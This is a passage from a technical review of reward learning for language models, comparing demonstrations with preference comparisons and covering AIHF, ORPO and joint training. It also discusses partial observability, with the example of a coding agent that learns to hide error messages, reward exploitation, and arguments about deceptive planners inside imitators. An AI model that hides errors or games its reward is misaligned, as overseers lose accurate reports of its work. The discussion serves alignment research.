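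| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, but the learned reward sometimes contributed little to this success. In Q\*bert it predicted true scores poorly, and the policy succeeded by repeating a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Pong the reward favoured long rallies that neither side won.

T-REX can learn from imperfect rankings. When Brown and colleagues replaced the true rankings with those of online workers, who ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. They also used it to learn useful rewards for simulated robots by assuming that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. DITTO later applied the same assumption to successive versions of a language model. But most demonstration datasets for language models have one unranked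 answer per prompt, so they contain no trend of improvement to extrapolate.

### Separating aims from mistakes

If a demonstrator makes mistakes, a learner meant to infer her aims has to separate them from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, the process, including her biases, that turns her reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy for every reward.

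Suppose a labeller writes that the capital of France is Paris, the capital of Japan is Tokyo and the capital of Australia is Sydney. All of the following explanations predict exactly these answers:

| Her aim | How she chooses | What would best serve that aim for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Tries to succeed, but is wrong about Australia | Canberra |
| Exactly the answers she gave | Succeeds perfectly | Sydney |
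| None | Gives these answers regardless | Anything |
| Any answers except those she gave | Fails as badly as possible | Anything but Sydney |
| False answers | Tries to fail, and is wrong about Australia | Anything but Canberra |

Watching a demonstrator answer more questions would not show which explanation of her answers is correct, since each can be extended to fit the new answers. This ambiguity is worse than the one that arises when demonstrators are optimal, because a learner may end up pursuing the opposite of what she wants.

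Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. "She wants exactly what she does" adds very little to that program. The sensible explanation also has to specify which of her answers are mistakes, and the reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer.

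The claim that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by examples. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of human bias needs a lot of detail. Even if the shortest program for a person's behaviour already works by combining beliefs with aims, so that separating them would add little length, simplicity wouldn't rule out the absurd explanations, because they would still be about as short as the sensible one.

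Choosing between two answers is behaviour, just as writing one is, so it can reflect a person's mistakes as well as her aims. A labeller who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will prefer the answer that names it. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by assuming that mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in quality grows. That assumption is more plausible for comparing answers than for writing them, because a writer's failures include everything she didn't know how to do.

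### How much a learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients "normative assumptions", and even modest ones can help a lot. In the example, suppose the learner assumes that the labeller cares only about whether answers are true and usually gets what she wants. Since two of her three answers are true, the learner should conclude that she wants true answers and say Canberra.

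Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either she plans close to optimally or the learner knows her aims in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones, but errors in the neural network that stood in for the planner outweighed the benefit.

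A learner may not need an exact model of human error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with bad news, which is that a tiny difference between how people behave and how the learner thinks they behave can ruin the inferred reward. But their example requires a person whose behaviour deviates at precisely the actions in the dataset. Under a condition that excludes such cases, they prove that

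$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ\* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards, π\* is how the person really behaves, and π̃ is how the learner assumes she would behave if she had the true reward. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The constant *c* comes from the condition that the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

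The theorem addresses only part of Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because it assumes that the data would identify the reward if the learner knew how the person behaves. Neural reward models also violate the condition, since many settings of their parameters give the same reward. Even so, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found that small errors in the human model caused only small errors in the reward in simple navigation tasks and a lunar landing game.

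Even mistakes can be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Her choice shows which reward she prefers, provided the learner knows she is an optimist.

### Two early tests on language models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared imitation with learning from comparisons in models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model to imitate the better answer in each pair, and another to score that answer above the worse one. They then tested how well each copy ranked new answers, using average log-probability per token as the imitator's score.

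In Askell and colleagues' experiments, models trained on comparisons did much better than models trained to imitate demonstrations on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, such as writing Python functions that must pass tests. Askell and colleagues explain that when quality varies, a model trained by imitation must either discard all but the best examples or learn from mediocre ones.

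This is good evidence that an imitator's probabilities make a poor reward for summaries. It doesn't show that training on comparisons produces models that write better, because the test involved no writing. The comparison models also saw both answers in each pair, while the imitators saw only one. A footnote in the paper suggests that developers without comparisons could train a model to distinguish expert examples from its own samples, which is the idea behind SPIN and the discriminator methods.

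When Meta built the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), many of the team at first preferred demonstrations to comparisons because demonstrations offer a denser signal. The team set aside millions of examples from other sources, commissioned better ones and stopped at 27,540. They compared 180 human answers with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often about as good, so they put more of the annotation effort into comparisons and eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

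*Llama 2* gives two reasons why this worked. Annotators write with varying skill, and SFT copies their worst answers along with their best, while a reward model quickly learns to score the worst answers low. The best annotators' writing ability also limits a model that imitates them, but people can judge answers that are better than any they could write. Both reasons are plausible, but Meta did not test them by training another model on demonstrations that cost as much as the comparisons. The decision also reflects what demonstrations cost in 2023, when people still had to write the good ones.

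### What comparisons leave out

A comparison gives no information about answers that nobody sampled. For example, a good doctor may first ask a patient with a headache what medicines they take. If the model never asks this, no choice between two of its answers can reward asking, but a single demonstration can show the behavior even if nobody thought to request it.

The same gap can mislead a reward model during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, their Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. To avoid this problem, Meta gathered new comparisons from its latest models every week. Fresh comparisons fix much of it, but developers have to keep paying for them, and they become less informative as the answers improve. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators 81%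 of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference.

People may be able to judge work that they couldn't produce, but only up to a point. When contractors chose between answers from Askell and colleagues' models, the models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

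Judges may also see too little of what a model does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a case with three possible actions, two of which look the same to the judge. A coding agent, for example, might be able to repair a fault, hide the error message or leave the error visible. Repairing and hiding both produce a clean log, so the judge's choices between a clean log and a visible error reveal only the average value of repairing and hiding, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely and values a clean log at one point, her choices fit a reward of 12 points for repairing and −10 for hiding, but they fit −10 for repairing and 12 for hiding just as well. A policy trained on the second reward would learn to hide errors. Showing judges the code as well as the log would help, as would a programmer's demonstration of the repair.

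### Whether imitation is safer

An imitator doesn't need to separate aims from mistakes. Trained on the labeller's three capitals, it gets two right, while a learner that inferred the reversed aim would get none. The imitator also has no learned score to exploit, so it avoids failures like the runaway length that a frozen discriminator caused in PARED. This advantage is smaller when the policy trained on a learned score has a strong KL penalty.

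Paul Christiano considers the appeal of copying people in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes in an easily understood way. His main objection is that real systems can't copy people perfectly, and the best imperfect copy may be useless. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. The person never takes ten seconds, so the robot imitates them most closely by knocking the blocks over every time.

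SFT's objective favours a robot that always fails, since failing is the only human behaviour the robot can reproduce. Ho and Ermon's adversarial method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also lower for a robot that always fails (0.59) than for one that stacks slowly 95% of the time (0.66). So inferring a reward helps only if the reward depends on the right features, such as whether the blocks end up stacked.

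A language model can fail in a similar way. If an expert looks up a paper and cites it, the easiest way for a model without access to the paper to imitate her is to copy her confident tone and invent a reference. Askell and colleagues had a related worry that a model may imitate an honest assistant's manner while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

Developers can reduce the mismatch by choosing demonstrations the model can reproduce. Christiano suggests imagining that the person operates the AI by remote control, with help from other AI systems where she lacks the skill. For many tasks, developers can also use the model's own successful answers, as Hou and colleagues did. Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising a reward, either inferred from behaviour or given by a rater, but he still wants to fix imitation because maximisation has its own dangers.

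Even a model that imitated people perfectly would have their faults. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post, worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Developers can filter out bad demonstrations, but not behaviour that no demonstration has yet shown. Reward models have a similar problem, since they learn from the judgements of equally fallible people.

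Another forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a model can predict human decisions well only by reproducing the planning behind them, so training may create a planner inside the model. This planner could be dangerous if its aims differed from those of the people it imitates. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including one about deceptive planners of this kind, and conclude that all six are flawed.

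This dispute matters less for the usual pipeline, where reinforcement learning follows SFT anyway, than for a system trained only to imitate. The practical safety question is whether the demonstration stage should infer a reward, which, unlike SFT, would add another learned score for the policy to exploit.

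## Learning one reward from demonstrations and preferences together

Most developers have both demonstrations and comparisons but fit a reward model only to the comparisons. They could instead fit one reward to both. Researchers tried this on games and robots before trying it on language models.

### Atari games and robot arms

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them access to the score. Each agent began by imitating an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The agent trained on the learned reward while the annotator kept judging new clips. In most runs, a program replaced the annotator and chose the clip with the higher true score.

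The demonstrations trained the agent directly, through the initial imitation and through a loss that kept the expert's actions ranked above others. In some runs, the researchers also used them to train the reward model. They paired the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstrations as better. SPIN later relied on the same assumption for text.

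Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and they beat human players at Pong and Enduro. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Q\*bert, agents did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, because random exploration rarely produces behavior worth preferring.

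Most of this benefit came from imitation. The automatic labels, which taught the reward model, made no significant difference in most games, though they helped in the three that are hardest to explore. In Breakout they lowered the score because the demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined the two kinds of data for robots with Bayes' rule. Like Ziebart and colleagues, they assumed that the reward for a movement ζ is a weighted sum of features that the designers choose. They then modelled people's demonstrations and comparisons as

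$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)\propto\exp(\kappa_D\,\theta\cdot f_\zeta),\qquad P(\zeta_1\succ\zeta_2\mid\theta)=\sigma\big(\kappa_P\,\theta\cdot(f_{\zeta_1}-f_{\zeta_2})\big)$$

The constants κ<sub>D</sub> and κ<sub>P</sub> measure how reliably people follow their own reward when they demonstrate and when they compare. The demonstrations give the learner a rough belief about the weights θ, and the comparisons refine it. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons produced a reward as accurate as that from 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving a robot arm.

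More demonstrations did not always help. For the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because the arm is hard to control and the demonstrations were poor. In a study with 15 people, participants preferred a robot trained on one demonstration and 15 comparisons to one trained on five demonstrations. The robot trained on five demonstrations often did not reach for its goal, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle.

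Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that when a learner chooses its own questions, collecting the demonstrations first is at least as good as any other order. This is because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a learner that already has one can ask better questions. RLHF uses the same order, though its developers rarely select comparisons this carefully. Bıyık and colleagues also treated demonstrations as a much noisier guide to the reward than comparisons, usually setting κ<sub>D</sub> to 0.02 while their comparison model in effect used a κ<sub>P</sub> of 1.

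### One reward for both datasets

These robot methods need hand-chosen features and a learner that generates its own questions. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, did without both. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), adds a Bradley–Terry term to maximum-likelihood IRL:

$$\max_r\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

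Here π<sub>r</sub> is the optimal policy for the reward *r* under the usual KL penalty, and *w* is the weight on demonstrations. The reward has to explain the judges' choices, and its optimal policy has to make the demonstrations likely.

The algorithm alternates between the policy and the reward:

1. It improves the policy against the current reward with PPO or a similar method.
2. It samples a demonstration, an answer *ỹ* from the new policy and a human comparison.
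3. It updates the reward model in the direction

$$w\big[\nabla r(x,y)-\nabla r(x,\tilde y)\big]+\big[1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big]\big[\nabla r_w-\nabla r_l\big]$$

where *r*<sub>w</sub> and *r*<sub>l</sub> are the rewards of the winning and losing answers. The first part is RFT's reward update. The second is the ordinary reward-modelling update, which fades once the reward model ranks the pair correctly.

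If *w* is zero, the first part disappears and the reward no longer depends on the policy. The developer can fit the reward model to the comparisons once and then train the policy against it, which is ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. In that case, demonstrations affect the result only if the developer uses the SFT model as the reference.

A simpler version of AIHF needs no reward model. If the reward can be any function, the developer can substitute DPO's implicit reward into the objective, which then becomes DPO with an added SFT term:

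$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Li, Zeng and colleagues call this Direct AIHF. They describe it as a relaxation of the full AIHF problem, but by the argument used to derive DPO, the two problems have the same optimum when the reward is unrestricted. Any advantage of the full method must therefore come from its separate reward model generalising differently or from training the policy on fresh samples.

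### Adding rewards or averaging data

Li, Zeng and colleagues argue that joint training makes better use of the data. Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, to which the base model assigns equal probability. Of 100 demonstrations, 90 show A, but only 3 of 10 comparisons favour A.

With separate stages, SFT gives A a probability of 90%, which corresponds to an implicit reward 2.20 points higher than B's. The reward learned from the comparisons is 0.85 points lower for A than for B (log(3/7) ≈ −0.85). The RLHF optimum adds the two rewards, as shown earlier, so A's total is 1.35 points higher and the final policy chooses A 79% of the time.

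In joint training, one reward has to explain all 110 observations. With β at 1 and a neutral base model, the probability *p* that the policy answers A is also the probability that a judge prefers A. The log-likelihood of the data is therefore

$$93\log p+17\log(1-p)$$

which is highest when *p* is 93/110, or 85%. Each comparison counts as one more observation alongside the demonstrations. The two methods differ more as comparisons accumulate:

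| Comparisons favouring A | Separate stages | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 79% | 85% |
| 30 of 100 | 79% | 60% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 79% | 35% |

Separate training stages give the reward the same weight whether it was learned from ten comparisons or a thousand. This is the best argument for joint training, since a reward learned from ten comparisons may be mostly noise. In an example from Li, Zeng and colleagues, two answers are equally good and each appears in 50 demonstrations, but the first wins 6 of 10 comparisons by chance. A model trained in separate stages gives the first answer 60% of the time, while a jointly trained model gives it 51% of the time.

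In practice, developers tune β rather than leaving it at 1, and a higher β already reduces the effect of an unreliable reward. In the original example, separate stages also give A 85% when β is about 1.7. A single β can't adapt to how much data each prompt has, but real datasets seldom have even two demonstrations for the same prompt, so joint training would rarely have repeated demonstrations to count.

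The averaging also depends on β being the same for the judges and the policy. The derivation assumes this, but AIHF's training objective uses the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which contains no β. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of only 0.044 points is enough for the policy to choose A 90% of the time, and a gap that small hardly affects how well the reward fits the comparisons. If every observation has equal weight, the jointly trained policy therefore still chooses A 90% of the time, while a policy trained in separate stages chooses B almost every time. To get a sensible balance, the developer has to tune *w*, just as one using separate stages tunes β.

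A deeper problem is that demonstrators and judges may have different aims. If both groups chose A 85% of the time, A would win three or fewer of ten comparisons only about once in 6,000 attempts, so it is much more likely that the groups behave differently. Perhaps A is a gentle bear story, which labellers find easier to write, and B is a funny one, which they prefer to read. The comparisons would then be the better guide, but averaging would let the demonstrations outweigh them. Palan and colleagues cite a similar finding that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive. Separate reliability constants like theirs would let a learner give the comparisons more weight, although someone still has to set the constants.

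Averaging can also be too cautious when the data agree. If 9 of the 10 comparisons had favoured A, separate stages would have chosen A 99% of the time and joint training only 90%. Joint training estimates how often people choose A, but a user who wants the better answer would prefer the model that chooses A more often.

Li, Zeng and colleagues give another example, with 50 possible answers of which the demonstrations cover only the first 45. SFT gives the other five zero probability, and no reward learned later can raise it, whereas joint training can learn their value from comparisons. The problem is milder in practice because a pretrained language model never gives an answer exactly zero probability, but a very unlikely answer may still never come up in training.

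### AIHF on language models

The first experiments used Pythia policies with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and a reward model with 1.4 billion. The demonstrations were 10,000 answers that raters had chosen in Anthropic-HH. A public reward model, Beaver-7B, scored the results. AIHF scored higher than RLHF at every policy size, from either of two supervised starting points, and stayed closer to its starting model. The table gives average scores for the 1-billion-parameter policy. IPO is a variant of DPO, and Self-Play AIHF replaces Direct AIHF's SFT term with a loss like SPIN's.

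| | 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| IPO | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF's lead over RLHF is several times the variation between runs. Doubling the comparisons raised RLHF's score by 0.19 and AIHF's by only 0.02, as one would expect if demonstrations can stand in for missing comparisons. The paper's published version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), likewise reports the largest gains when there is much more of one kind of data than the other. Direct AIHF did far worse than the full method, so a separate reward model or fresh samples must matter here. However, all the scores came from another reward model, and the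 "demonstrations" were responses that people had already preferred to an alternative.

The larger experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT. It used 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,100 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The last column shows the average score on the six leaderboard tests that Chen and colleagues used for SPIN.

| | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
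|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.0 | 39.9 | 59.5 |
| SPIN | 43.7 | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| DPO | 53.2 | 39.2 | 63.2 |
| Direct AIHF | 60.0 | 39.8 | 64.3 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 58.3 | 44.2 | 64.5 |
| AIHF | 58.4 | 40.6 | 64.8 |

AIHF beat DPO by 1.6 points, and TruthfulQA accounts for more than half of the difference. SPIN's results showed that a change in style can raise TruthfulQA scores without making a model more careful. Full AIHF was only half a point better than Direct AIHF, which is much simpler.

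This comparison also lacks the most important baseline, which is AIHF's sampling procedure with a reward model trained only on preferences. The researchers' hardware could not run PPO at this size, so they instead sampled several answers from AIHF's current policy, scored them with its reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. The model they label RLHF is Zephyr-7B-beta, whose makers trained it with ordinary DPO on fixed pairs, so part of AIHF's gain may come from fresh samples.

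Direct AIHF's average score rose as the weight on demonstrations, *w*, fell, from 63.5 at 0.01 to 63.8 at 0.001 and 64.3 at 0.0001. This trend suggests that the policy does best when it hardly imitates the demonstrations at all. At the start of training, DPO pushes each answer's log-probability with a force of β/2. If β is 0.1, a common choice, that is 500 times stronger than the push from an SFT term with the smallest weight. It is also hard to see how such a weak term could add a full point to DPO's score.

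The clearest evidence that demonstrations improved the reward comes from RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers:

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons alone | 95.1 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| AIHF | 94.4 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

All of the improvement is in reasoning, where AIHF gained 7.5 points. DPO's implicit reward averaged only 51.2. This test measures the reward itself, using labelled pairs rather than another model as the judge. It would be useful to know whether the gain remains when both reward models train against the same policy samples.

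### Where the demonstrations are much better

In simulated walking tasks, Li, Zeng and colleagues made the demonstrations better than any behaviour in the comparisons. For a one-legged hopping robot, the rejected behaviour earned an average true reward of 2,345, the preferred behaviour 3,025 and the demonstrations 3,560. RLHF started from a policy that had imitated the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning hardly improved it. AIHF started from a random policy and did better than RLHF on all three robots. The experiment's design favours joint learning, because a reward learned from the comparisons alone has no examples of excellent behaviour to fit. The design also resembles a real situation, in which experts write the demonstrations and judges compare a weak model's answers.

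One experiment checked for reward exploitation by training policies to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true score. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, AIHF's reward model scored its final policy's reviews much as the classifier did, but RLHF's did not. But AIHF's reward model, unlike RLHF's, keeps training on the policy's answers, and Ibarz and colleagues found that this difference alone can be decisive. When they froze a successful reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit it in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and the true score collapsed.

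### ORPO

ORPO, by Hong and colleagues, also merges the stages, but it has no explicit reward and no reference model. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w\mid x)}{1-P(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(y_l\mid x)}{1-P(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is SFT on the winning answer, and the second compares the two answers' odds. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference losses, treats the SFT term as a regulariser and notes that averaging over tokens also corrects for answer length.

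The second term, which uses odds, is weak compared with the SFT term. Suppose the winning answer's tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 and the losing answer's 0.4. The SFT term pushes up the winner's average log-probability with a gradient of size 1. With λ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the odds term adds 0.08 to that gradient and pushes down the loser's average log-probability with a gradient of size 0.07. They chose odds over a plain ratio of probabilities because a plain ratio would suppress the losing answers too strongly in a model that is still learning the task.

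ORPO takes less computation than DPO because it needs only two forward passes for each pair, both through the policy, while DPO needs two more through a reference model. In tests with a reward model as judge, ORPO beat SFT and PPO at every size from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Against DPO on HH-RLHF, it won 42% of comparisons at the smallest size, 49% at 350 million parameters and 71% at the largest. Its answers to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's.

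ORPO has almost no advantage over a well-tuned pipeline. Zephyr-7B-beta starts from the same Mistral base model and is trained with SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback. On the first version of AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons and ORPO trained on UltraFeedback won 87.9%. On the second version, ORPO won 11.3% and Zephyr 11.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Matching Zephyr in one stage without UltraChat is still an achievement, but it doesn't show that joint training uses demonstrations better, because ORPO merges the two stages without combining two datasets. Its demonstrations are the winning answers from UltraFeedback's comparisons.

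### Joint and sequential training compared

Fernando, Shen and colleagues tested joint training of the policy more directly in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024). They judged a model by a weighted sum of its SFT and DPO losses. They proved that for some datasets, training on one loss and then the other leaves a gap between this sum and its lowest possible value that doesn't close, however long each stage runs.

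In the two-answer example, suppose the developer runs DPO first and then SFT until it converges. The final policy gives A a probability of exactly 90%, the same as if it had never been trained on the comparisons. The theorem covers this order, which reverses the usual pipeline but is common when developers keep updating a finished model. In the usual order, the KL penalty preserves some of what the model learned from SFT. Fernando and colleagues reply that the penalty applies only on the preference dataset's prompts, so the model can still forget what it learned on other prompts.

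Adding the two losses at every step avoids the gap but needs much more memory. ALRIGHT instead chooses one loss at random for each step, and the probability of choosing the DPO loss equals its weight in the sum. A variant called MAXRIGHT picks the loss adaptively. On Llama-3-8B, these methods improved on sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU and up to 31% in win rate, using almost no extra computing resources. Wang, Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a weighted sum of the two losses worked poorly.

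Two papers from 2025 suggest that the harm from training in separate stages depends on what the stages are. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) finds that SFT changes a model's weights far more than reinforcement learning does, in every layer. SFT can therefore overwrite what the model learned from earlier reinforcement learning, which is a smaller concern when SFT comes first. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) compares training on several preference datasets in turn with training on all of them at once. The resulting policies disagreed on only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs, close to the variation between repeated runs. That experiment used a 135-million-parameter model and no demonstrations, so it shows only that order matters little when the objective stays the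 same.

Preference optimisation after SFT remains the norm, which *Value Drifts* (2025) attributes to stability and better overall performance. Developers who train in this order can still use part of the joint approach. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that its model called itself ChatGLM after SFT but only "an AI assistant" after RLHF. Its developers fixed this kind of forgetting by continuing to train on a small number of human-written answers during reinforcement learning, using the ordinary next-token loss without learning a reward from the demonstrations.
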